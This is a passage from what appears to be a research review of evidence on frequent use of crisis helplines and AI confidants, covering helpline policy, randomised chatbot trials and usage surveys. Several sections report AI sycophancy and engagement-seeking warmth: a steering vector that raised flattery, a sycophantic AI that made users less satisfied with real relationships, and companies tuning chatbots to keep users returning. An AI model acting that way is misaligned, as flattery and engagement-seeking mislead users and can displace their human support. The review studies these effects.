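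Users' ratings are also inconclusive. People who later returned to Open Up rated their first session slightly more helpful than one-time users did (3.60 versus 3.44 out of 5), but only about one in six users completed the survey. In interviews for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young adults who had used crisis text lines several times called them "hit or miss" and said they had not strongly increased or reduced their suicidal thoughts. Either a helpful or an unhelpful conversation can lead someone to return.

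### What helplines should do about frequent calling

Pirkis and colleagues want helplines to offer frequent callers one specially trained worker each. Callers who accepted would give up anonymity. The caller and worker would agree on goals, a plan for emergencies, and when and for how long the person could call. The worker would ask about progress since the last conversation and steer the caller away from going over the same events. Calls could taper from daily to two or three times a week, and later to weekly, fortnightly and monthly. A person in an acute crisis could still ring the ordinary line.

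This would make on-demand support more like therapy, with planned gaps and an intended end. Like Sweden's brief admission scheme, it would have limits agreed in advance. The proposal was untested when Pirkis and colleagues published it, and they asked for a randomised trial. They wanted researchers to count calls to both services, because people might keep ringing the ordinary line between appointments.

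Mishara and colleagues are less confident about any particular approach. Only nine of the 27 studies they reviewed looked specifically at people who called at least eight times a month. Another nine included anyone who had called more than once, so their "frequent" callers could include someone who rang twice in a year. The rest gave no clear definition.

The reviewers collected ten recommendations from this literature, including strict limits, a dedicated helper, scheduled calls from the helpline, help from family and friends, and carrying on as before. They found too little evidence that any of them works. A dedicated helper, which is central to the plan by Pirkis and colleagues, might give more consistent support, but could also encourage dependence and cut the caller off from other helpers with a more useful approach. Persuading people to stop calling assumes that other services can help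 them more, yet many frequent callers already use those services and find them inadequate.

Mishara and colleagues also question whether the problem lies with the callers. Helplines train their staff to resolve a crisis in one conversation, so staff may feel frustrated or incompetent when someone with a lasting illness calls repeatedly. If long-term contact helps that person, the helpline may need to change its purpose. The reviewers want researchers to study whether callers benefit, rather than focus on how to reduce calls.

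Both groups regard frequent callers as people with serious needs, and both want better trials. They disagree mainly about whether there is already good reason to think that open access makes frequent calling worse. Lifeline's research foundation commissioned the work by Pirkis and colleagues partly because Lifeline could answer more calls if frequent callers rang less. This helps explain why Pirkis and colleagues treat frequent calling as a behaviour to reduce, though it does not make their conclusion wrong.

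The most recent guidance, LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), tells helplines not to deny service as a punishment or impose discretionary limits, because these responses are ineffective and could do harm. But it also warns that frequent calling can harm the caller if nobody manages it, and it advises managers to set realistic targets for reducing it. It recommends that staff talk openly with callers about how often they call, keep each conversation to a single problem and check on every call whether the person is safe.

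The guide objects to limits but also recommends that helplines consider the model with set calling times, probably because it distinguishes a schedule that the caller has helped to plan from a limit that a tired supporter imposes mid-call. That distinction seems sensible, but it rests on professional judgement. The review by Mishara and colleagues, which the guide cites, found too little evidence to show that an agreed schedule helps or that a plain limit harms.

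### Fewer calls and better lives

The few studies of ways to change frequent calling mostly measured the number of calls or time on the phone. In 1980, Barmann studied 14 Americans who had called at least five times a day for a month or more. Other small studies tested call limits at a Canadian helpline and letter-writing with five frequent callers. Spittal and colleagues considered all of these approaches promising because calls or call time fell. Pirkis and colleagues also report weaker evidence, from the Canadian study, that suicidality fell.

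Even the reduction in calls is hard to interpret, because researchers select frequent callers during a period of heavy calling, and many would probably have called less later without any intervention. Australian callers' accounts and the Hong Kong records both show that people can call very often for a while and then stop.

A fall in calls also doesn't show whether a limit helped the caller. Suppose a helpline introduces a limit and a man goes from 60 calls a month to 10. He may be sleeping better and seeing his brother again. He may have moved his other 50 calls to a different helpline, or he may be sitting at home with the same thoughts and nobody to tell. The helpline's records would show the same drop in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure his symptoms, his suicidal thoughts, his contact with other people and his use of other services.

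A more recent Australian programme came closer to this. Trained helpers called each participant 12 times, and interviews with 20 people suggested that they were satisfied and that some had improved. But Mishara and colleagues point out that the programme had no comparison group and that only 45% of participants were still taking part at the end. People who were doing badly may have been more likely to leave.

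The evidence is better for helpline callers in general. In a randomised trial by Farrer and colleagues (2011), described by Spittal and colleagues, callers who received an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy ended up less depressed than those who received the usual service. Adding telephone support to the course made no detectable difference. The trial suggests that a structured programme can help people who ring a helpline, but it did not test whether frequent callers should ring less.

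The style of conversation may matter too. Mishara and Daigle (1997) studied 617 calls to two suicide prevention centres in Canada. Among most callers, the immediate danger fell more when staff relied more on a warm, non-directive style based on the psychologist Carl Rogers's work. There was no significant link among repeat callers whom the centres classed as chronic. Perhaps people who have had many sympathetic conversations gain less from another one. But staff did not choose their style at random, and they may have changed it when a call was going badly.

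Another useful outcome is whether a conversation leads to help from someone else. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* surveyed 247 users of a German chat service, whose average age was 17. Of these, 49% said they had contacted the person or service their counsellor recommended, most often a psychotherapist or similar service, a school psychologist or their parents. The respondents were ordinary users who chose to answer a follow-up survey, so the proportion could be quite different among heavy users. Still, the survey shows that an anonymous chat can lead to support from other people as well as replace it.

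Newer research has not filled the main gap. Xu and colleagues suggest giving persistent-intensive users fixed appointments with the same counsellor and firmer time limits, but they did not test either idea or track how users changed over the long term. *Factors associated with repeat contact with an out-of-hours mental health crisis service* (Richards, Eyles and colleagues, 2025), a study of a walk-in alternative to clinical crisis care in Bath, still describes the evidence on repeat use of such services as limited.

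### Crowding out other callers and harming the user

Helplines limit frequent callers mainly because they may prevent others from getting through and because calling often may be bad for the callers themselves. A single rule, such as a 30-minute limit, can address both problems, so helplines have had little need to separate them. The distinction matters for an AI that can talk to many people at once, because only the second problem applies.

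Frequent calls to a telephone crisis line make it harder for other people to get through. In 2014, Lifeline received 884,000 crisis calls and answered 735,000, leaving about one in six unanswered. A supporter who spends half an hour with one person can't pick up the phone for someone else, who may be about to attempt suicide. Even if a frequent caller benefits from every conversation, a helpline may be right to limit their calls because another caller needs the time more. Some supporters also report frustration and burnout from frequent calls.

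This reason largely doesn't apply to an AI confidant. A company can run many conversations at once and add computing capacity as demand grows, so Ben's sixth conversation on a Thursday doesn't keep a stranger waiting. The AI doesn't burn out either. Some scarcity remains, because computing costs money, a service can become overloaded at busy times, and the time of any staff who take over urgent conversations is as scarce as a helpline supporter's. These are reasons to manage costs and protect staff time, but they don't show that users should talk to the AI less.

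The evidence from crisis lines that frequent calling harms the callers themselves is much weaker. It consists mainly of interviews in which some callers describe brief relief and growing reliance, along with the concerns of experienced staff. Researchers have not shown that frequent callers do better when a helpline limits them. Halving their calls would still shorten the wait for other people, but an AI company has no queue, so to justify halving conversations it would need to show that its users are better off.

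A limit could also harm the people it is meant to protect, since many of the heaviest users seem to be at risk of suicide. For this reason, Pirkis and colleagues would still let callers who have agreed to ring only at set times use the ordinary line in an emergency.

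## Experiments that assigned people to talk with an AI

Since 2024, researchers have run several trials in which people talked to an AI daily or almost daily for a few weeks. Most assigned people to conditions at random, which avoids the main weakness of the crisis-line research, where people may call more because they are more distressed. But nearly all the trials gave everyone a similar amount of contact and varied something else, such as the AI's manner or the topic. They are therefore better evidence on what an AI confidant should be like than on how often people should use one.

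### Five levels of relationship-seeking

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these trials. It studied *relationship-seeking AI*, meaning an AI that acts as if it wants a bond with the user. Such an AI may claim to have feelings, disclose things about itself or show a personal interest in how the user is doing.

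The team recruited 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned an AI with one of five levels of relationship-seeking, and either emotional topics, such as health and relationships, or debates about UK policy. Half the participants also had an AI that remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most outcomes.

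To set the level, the researchers used a *steering vector*. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer to produce a reply. Kirk and colleagues assembled thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other distant. From these pairs they trained a single fixed list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it to the activations at a middle layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely:

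new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The five levels were λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model, Llama 3.1, replied normally at 0, coldly and formally at −1, and as warmly and personally as the trial allowed at 1. By the researchers' scoring, the median chatbot released in 2025 would be at about 0.28.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. The researchers simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. This test used somewhat stronger settings than the trial.

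The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so some of the effects of relationship-seeking may come from flattery.

Kirk and colleagues use "dose" in their title to mean the intensity of the AI's relationship-seeking, not the amount of contact. Everyone in the main trial had the same schedule, so the study's dose-response curves show the effect of making an AI warmer and cannot show the effect of talking to it more. They are therefore not comparable with Howard's curve for therapy sessions.

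### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with AI.

After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the AI was on scales from 0 to 100. Averaged over the month, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 7.4 points more engaging than the distant versions (λ below 0). The gap shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. About half of that change came from falling ratings for the relationship-seeking versions, and the other half from rising ratings for the distant ones. Participants found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

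The main measure of wanting was *separation distress*, or how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished. Distress was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. It rose by about 2 points a week across all conditions, and slightly faster when the AI was more relationship-seeking. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood by the AI.

Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Some of it may be the ordinary sadness that therapy patients also feel when treatment ends. Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sad that something is over without craving more of it.

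People who had talked to relationship-seeking AI said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. At the end of the experiment, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave or stay to say goodbye. 44% stayed, although it took extra time and they weren't paid for it.

The moderate level of warmth, λ = 0.5, produced the highest engagement ratings, the most attachment and the most interest in future companionship, while the warmest version put some people off. The typical 2025 chatbot, at about 0.28, was closer to the moderate level than to any of the other four. A company that adjusted its chatbot's manner to keep people coming back could therefore end up near that level without building something that seemed extreme.

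People assigned to emotional topics also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it had told them. Relationship-seeking raised the same score by only 2.7 points. Part of the difference between topics may arise because a policy debate gives people little personal advice to act on. But the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, so people who confided in the AI relied on it more over time.

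### How many people wanted the AI more while liking it less

Averages can hide the combination that worries addiction researchers, so Kirk and colleagues also tracked each person's liking and wanting over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The researchers see signals of dependency in the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less, though such signals fall well short of dependence itself. The classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, so a small change counts as much as a large one. Someone who grew slightly bored with the AI but wanted it more in the final week because they felt sad could fall into this group.

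To express how much relationship-seeking adds to the risk, the team calculated a *number needed to harm*. This is how many people must be exposed for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 assigned to relationship-seeking AI instead of distant AI. The published statistics imply that about 25% of people showed it with relationship-seeking AI and 21% with distant AI, so most of that 25% would probably have shown it with distant AI too.

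The number fell to 11 in the comparison between people who discussed emotional topics with relationship-seeking AI and people who discussed politics with distant AI, which implies shares of about 27% and 18%. This comparison is more relevant to AI confidants because people who confide in a friendly chatbot get both the warmth and the emotional topics. If the effect holds outside the trial, one person in 11 would be many people among the millions who use AI this way.

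The trial allowed participants only one short conversation each weekday. Attachment evidently can grow without unlimited access, so a daily cap might not prevent it. But because participants who wanted more time with the study's AI couldn't have it, the trial can't show whether people who want an AI more while liking it less go on to use it more, as Lipson would expect.

### Mood and mental health after a month

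Relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 points more than distant AI did, but this advantage shrank over the month. Relationship-seeking AI made no detectable difference to psychosocial health, measured by two scores that combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude 0.2, the usual standard for a small effect.

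People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That would be about a third of a point on the depression questionnaire from the earlier example, which has a standard deviation of 6 points. The difference is too small for anyone to notice, but it is the opposite of what people hope for when they confide in someone.

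Everyone in the main trial talked to an AI, so its randomised comparisons can't show whether talking to an AI is better or worse than not talking to one. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared them with 1,506 people in a separate study, who had one session with the AI and answered a follow-up survey about five weeks later. After a month of daily conversations, people who had discussed emotional topics were doing about as well as those who had done so once. People who had debated politics every day were doing somewhat better than those who had debated it once. The researchers suggest that daily emotional conversations may have taken time that people could have spent on something more useful.

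That suggestion is tentative because the team did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. Participants in the two studies came from the same recruitment pool, but people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for a single session. The same problem affects the finding that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation. The comparison between one conversation and a month is the only part of the study that concerns the amount of contact, and it has the weakest design.

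### Time spent in the MIT and OpenAI trial

An earlier four-week trial shows how easily a randomised study can produce findings that do not rest on random assignment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chat mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

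The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four. The first version of the paper, which Fang and colleagues posted in March 2025, reported effects of voice and topic. Those effects are not in the revised analysis, so articles that still cite them are out of date.

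The trial compared nine combinations of mode and conversation type, with about 330 people in each mode and each type. At that size, it could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.06 standard deviations that Kirk and colleagues found for emotional topics. The result is evidence against large differences between text and voice, or between personal and impersonal chat. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it does not show that chatbots are harmless.

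The finding most relevant to unlimited access is a correlation. Participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. They had to use it for at least five minutes a day, but chose how much longer to talk. Reverse causation is therefore possible, since people may well talk to a chatbot for longer when they are lonely. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so the random assignment does not rule this out.

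### Replika compared with word games

A trial can show what talking to an AI adds only if it has a comparison group that does something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. Both groups spent at least ten minutes a day on their task for 21 days. Comparing the two groups controls for the effects of having a daily routine, being in a study and spending time on a screen.

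The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (including feelings of belonging) or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect, but a large benefit or harm from ten minutes a day seems unlikely.

Guingrich and Graziano also looked for people who were affected more than others. Those who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. The impact scores reflected the size of the effect but not its direction, so a person who thought Replika had helped a friendship scored the same as one who thought it had done equal damage. The result therefore suggests who might be most affected, but not whether they end up better or worse off. The researchers also did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed.

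*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This counts against the idea that companion apps hook most people who try them. But the researchers recruited paid volunteers, and people who seek out an AI companion may form a habit more easily.

### Short-lived relief and what other people provide

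People often feel better right after talking to an AI. In a week-long experiment described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a conversation and were about 7.6 points lower afterwards. But loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group. The researchers suspected that the daily check-ins themselves felt caring.

In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, researchers assigned 296 first-year students to text a randomly chosen fellow student every day, to chat with a supportive AI called Sam, or to write a one-sentence journal entry. The university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative right after talking to Sam than after journaling, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Sam's messages expressed more empathy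 than the human partners' did. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that Sam's users missed the chance to give support in return.

After the study, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, even though Sam was always available. Sam's users came next, followed by the journal writers. First-year students have many potential friends nearby, however, and the senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, notes that an AI could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults.

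These trials fit the part of Lipson's account in which comfort comes quickly but has little lasting effect. They do not test the rest, because none measured whether people came back with the same worry sooner each time or became less able to bear uncertainty.

### The same contact with a more flattering AI

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how the AI responded to people's views while keeping the conversation schedule the same. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an AI every other day or had no AI conversations as part of the study. One AI affirmed whatever the user thought, another stayed neutral and offered several perspectives, and a third challenged the user. All three had the same instructions on tone, so the comparison separates agreement from warmth better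 than a steering vector did.

People who talked to the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a small effect size of 0.20). They did not spend less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people they knew, and this seemed to explain part of their lower satisfaction. They also became nearly as willing to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family.

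A shorter experiment in the same paper suggests how an AI could displace a conversation with a friend. After one discussion of a personal problem, people who had used the sycophantic AI were more likely than users of the neutral one to feel they had talked about it enough (an effect of 0.26). They also expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort.

Both groups had conversations on the same schedule, so the difference in satisfaction must come from the replies. Halving the number of conversations might reduce the effect, but so might a less flattering AI, which people could still talk to at night. Users may not choose that AI, however. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they found it easy to talk to and felt understood.

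### Chatbots built for therapy

Trials of chatbots designed to treat mental health problems have had more encouraging results. Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, uses generative AI to deliver therapy by text. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested it with 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms of all three conditions fell more among people who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

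The 106 people who received Therabot could answer its prompts or start a conversation whenever they needed to talk. They used it for about six hours on average, roughly the length of eight therapy sessions. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among those with depression. That figure compares the same people before and after treatment, so it includes improvement that would have happened anyway. The comparison with the waiting list is better evidence that Therabot helped.

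Earlier chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy also did well when compared with modest alternatives. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds short-term reductions in depression in all of them, but mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial it covers, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who received only information, with an effect size of about 0.44. The groups did not differ significantly in anxiety.

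The table compares the Therabot trial with the trials of general and companion chatbots. The hours for the other three trials are calculated from the schedule participants were asked to follow.

| Trial | Approximate time with the AI | Compared with | Main result for wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1.7 to 3.3 hours over four weeks | More or less relationship-seeking versions | No difference in emotional or social health |
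| Fang and colleagues | At least 2.3 hours over four weeks | Other modes and topics | No significant differences |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 3.5 hours over three weeks | Word games | No overall difference in loneliness or social health |
| Heinz and colleagues | About 6 hours | Waiting list | Larger falls in symptoms |

This table doesn't show that six hours works and three does not, because any of three other differences could explain why only Therabot's users improved more than the comparison group. Therabot's users had clinical problems and therefore more room to improve than a sample of the general public. They were also compared with people on a waiting list, who are easier to outperform than people playing word games because they know they are not getting the treatment. And Therabot taught techniques from established therapies, while the companion chatbots mostly provided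 company.

The Therabot trial showed that people can get better while having a chatbot available whenever they want it. This is limited evidence against the broadest version of Lipson's claim, that availability ruins even good AI therapy. The trial had no group who could use Therabot only at set times, and such a group might have improved more or less. Average use of six hours also suggests that most people did not talk to it all day despite having unlimited access.

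*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot trial that randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. Comparing the two chatbots was meant to help separate the benefit of treatment from the benefit of having something to talk to. Groups of about 60 can reliably reveal only moderate or large differences, so a much bigger trial would be needed to tell whether the specialised chatbot has a small advantage.

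### Trials that changed how much people used AI

Two studies varied how much people talked with an AI. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked one group to talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi about emotional and social matters for at least ten minutes a day. The other group used AI as they normally would. Of the 149 people who completed the five-week study, 89 were in the first group and 60 in the second.

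Attachment to the AI increased by 33 percentage points more in the group that confided daily, though with a wide confidence interval (2 to 64). Dependence, measured by a questionnaire on symptoms such as excessive use and loss of control, did not increase more in that group (estimated difference −0.7 percentage points, confidence interval −11.7 to 10.3). At the end, about 15% of each group had at least one symptom (13 of the 89 daily users and 9 of the 60 others).

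People who confided in an AI every day grew fonder of it and were more likely to call it a main source of emotional support, but they didn't report more loss of control, which fits the distinction between reliance and dependence. One participant cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT. Daily users also agreed slightly more that AI had worsened their mental health, but their average was only 1.57, compared with 1.22 for the others, on a scale where 1 means "strongly disagree".

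The study has important weaknesses. Chandra and colleagues balanced the groups on gender, earlier AI use and mental health conditions, which protects less against other differences than fully random assignment does. About a quarter of participants dropped out. The researchers also reminded daily users that staff could read their conversations, which may have discouraged them from confiding what they would tell an AI in private. Ten minutes a day was a minimum, and the study had no group with capped use for comparison.

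The second study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the most common services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was still present, at 0.16. People in the 14-day group also saw others in person more often. Some wrote that they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Mood and general wellbeing did not change detectably.

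This experiment is the closest to a direct test of whether less AI is better, and it gives Lipson's side some support. It also suggests that AI can displace human contact even when people don't confide in it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, for example, may miss a phone call with her mother. But 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. People who depend on an AI for comfort might have reacted quite differently, for better or worse.

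The heaviest daily users benefited no more from giving up AI than lighter users did, although they should have benefited most if each hour with AI added to loneliness. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could hide a real relationship. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become a bigger part of their routines, so giving it up changed more of their day.

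Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who had agreed to two weeks without AI may have expected to become more sociable. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey of the main study. The researchers adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results, but a small bias could still produce an effect of 0.10.

Neither study compared limited with unlimited access to the same AI confidant, and no published trial appears to have done so. Nor does any trial appear to have given people the same number of emotional conversations with an AI and varied the spacing, though researchers have compared once-weekly with twice-weekly sessions with human therapists. The trials offer some reassurance for someone like Ana, who talks for an hour a week, because a few hours of contact over a month did little measurable harm on average. They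 offer less for Ben, even though he talks for no longer each week than she does, because no trial assigned anyone to six conversations in one night.

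## Usage records and surveys of people who confide in AI

Companies' usage records and surveys of users are the main evidence on what people do with unlimited access to an AI confidant, because in most AI trials researchers decide roughly how often people talk to it. Heavy users are often worse off, but a single survey can't rule out that distress led to the heavy use rather than the reverse. Studies that survey the same people several times are more useful because they can show which tends to come first.

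### How emotional use is spread among heavy users

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They used a language model to answer set questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT used a pet name. They concentrated on the heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature.

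The researchers looked closely at about 6,000 of these users. For most of the emotional signs, the majority of users showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Only the top tenth of users showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. If everyone had the same number of conversations, and nine in ten users showed a sign in 1% of theirs while the rest showed it in 30%, the top tenth would account for 77% of all conversations with that sign.

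A few people therefore account for much of the emotional use, just as 3% of Lifeline's callers made most of its calls. All 6,000 people used ChatGPT heavily, but most rarely showed signs of confiding in it, so hours of use would be a poor way to find those who did. The figures may not apply to typical users today, because the data come from late 2024 and most signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones.

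In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) studied 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes. Three-quarters named a general assistant as their companion. Participants spent an average of about 5.5 hours a week with their companion, nearly as long as Therabot's users talked in their whole trial. The standard deviation was 7.5 hours, so some people talked far more than average and many talked less.

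Sahandi and Banks sorted these users into five profiles, from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who felt an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for, but loneliness differed little between the profiles. The AI may have made people feel cared for without making them less lonely, or the people with the closest bonds may have started out lonelier and become less lonely until they were about level with the others. We can't tell which explanation is right from one survey.

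### Companionship and wellbeing

The clearest link between intensive AI companionship and low wellbeing comes from a study of Character.AI users. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Asking people why they use an AI may therefore miss many who have come to treat it as company.

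People who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, by roughly half a standard deviation. The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively and those who disclosed more about themselves. Among users in general, however, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing. It is hard to explain both results by the amount of use alone.

The researchers' measure of intensity also covers more than time. It includes how many chatbots a person feels able to talk to about private matters, whether chatbots are part of their daily routine, and whether they are proud to tell people about using them. Someone who is cheerful and open about using chatbots as a hobby could score highly. The result therefore doesn't show that an extra hour a day is good for most people or bad for those seeking company.

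People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, which suggests that isolation leads some people to it. The university's article about the study is titled *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The survey results are compatible with AI companions worsening loneliness, but equally compatible with unhappy people seeking more company from chatbots.

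A survey in Guangzhou, China, distinguishes reliance from dependence more directly. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human connections. But among users, those more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for frequency of use. Participants were surveyed only once and the measure of dependence still needs validating, so the study provides only modest support for the distinction.

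### Long, clustered sessions and short, regular ones

*Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) is the only one of these studies that looks closely at the timing of AI support. It linked usage records to a survey of people who used Mental, an app marketed mainly to men. Users choose sessions of about 8, 15 or 30 minutes. The analysis covers 112 people who had completed at least five sessions.

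The first, α, describes the mix of session lengths. It is high when most of someone's sessions are short and low when long sessions make up a larger part of their use.

The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly someone's use is spread over days. A person who talks for ten minutes on each of 30 days scores 0, while a person who splits the same 300 minutes equally over three of those days scores 0.9.

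The researchers split users at the middle value of each measure, which gave four groups. Depression scores could run from 0 to 24 and anxiety scores from 0 to 21.

| Pattern of use | People | Average sessions | Average total minutes | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long sessions, clustered | 25 | 29.9 | 367 | 3.48 | 2.68 |
| Long sessions, evenly spread | 31 | 63.9 | 1,022 | 8.29 | 7.97 |
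| Short sessions, clustered | 31 | 11.6 | 181 | 6.23 | 5.97 |
| Short sessions, evenly spread | 25 | 12.8 | 172 | 10.60 | 10.00 |

The average anxiety score in the last group is above the clinical threshold of 8 that England's public therapy service uses, and the average in the first group is far below it. Total time with the AI doesn't explain the difference, because the most anxious group spent the least time and the heaviest users had scores in between.

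The researchers measured symptoms only once, after most of the use had happened, so nobody knows how anxious each group was at the start. The results therefore don't show that people should save up their worries for a few long conversations. McAlister and colleagues suggest that people with persistent symptoms may return regularly because they still need support.

Another likely explanation is that low scores led to clustered use, because some people in the "clustered" groups may have recovered and then stopped using the app, as the good-enough level model would predict. If the Gini calculation includes days without any use, as the high values suggest, someone who used the app intensively for a month and then stopped would have a high coefficient. The survey could have included such people, since it was open to former users and the records went back as far as 17 months.

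The result also depends on how many sessions people needed to be included. Pattern of use accounted for 18% of the variation in anxiety among the 112 people with at least five sessions, but only 2% among the roughly 190 with at least two. The link with depression shrank in the same way, and neither link remained statistically significant. The researchers reasonably argue that they need five sessions to measure a pattern reliably, but nobody has tested that cut-off for this purpose. Splitting people at the middle value also puts users with nearly identical habits in different groups if they fall on opposite sides of it.

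Respondents chose to take part and received a $20 gift card. The app's developer paid the researchers' company to serve as its scientific team. The study is best treated as a reason to run a trial that assigns people to different patterns of use.

Such a trial would need a finer measure of timing than the Gini coefficient, which would be identical for Ana and Ben because both talk for an hour on one day a week. The coefficient reflects gaps between days, but not the twelve-minute gaps that make Ben's use resemble reassurance-seeking.

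### Whether loneliness or use comes first

The best evidence on whether turning to chatbots for companionship precedes loneliness or follows it comes from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a study by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. They surveyed people four times, four months apart. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. At each survey, 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

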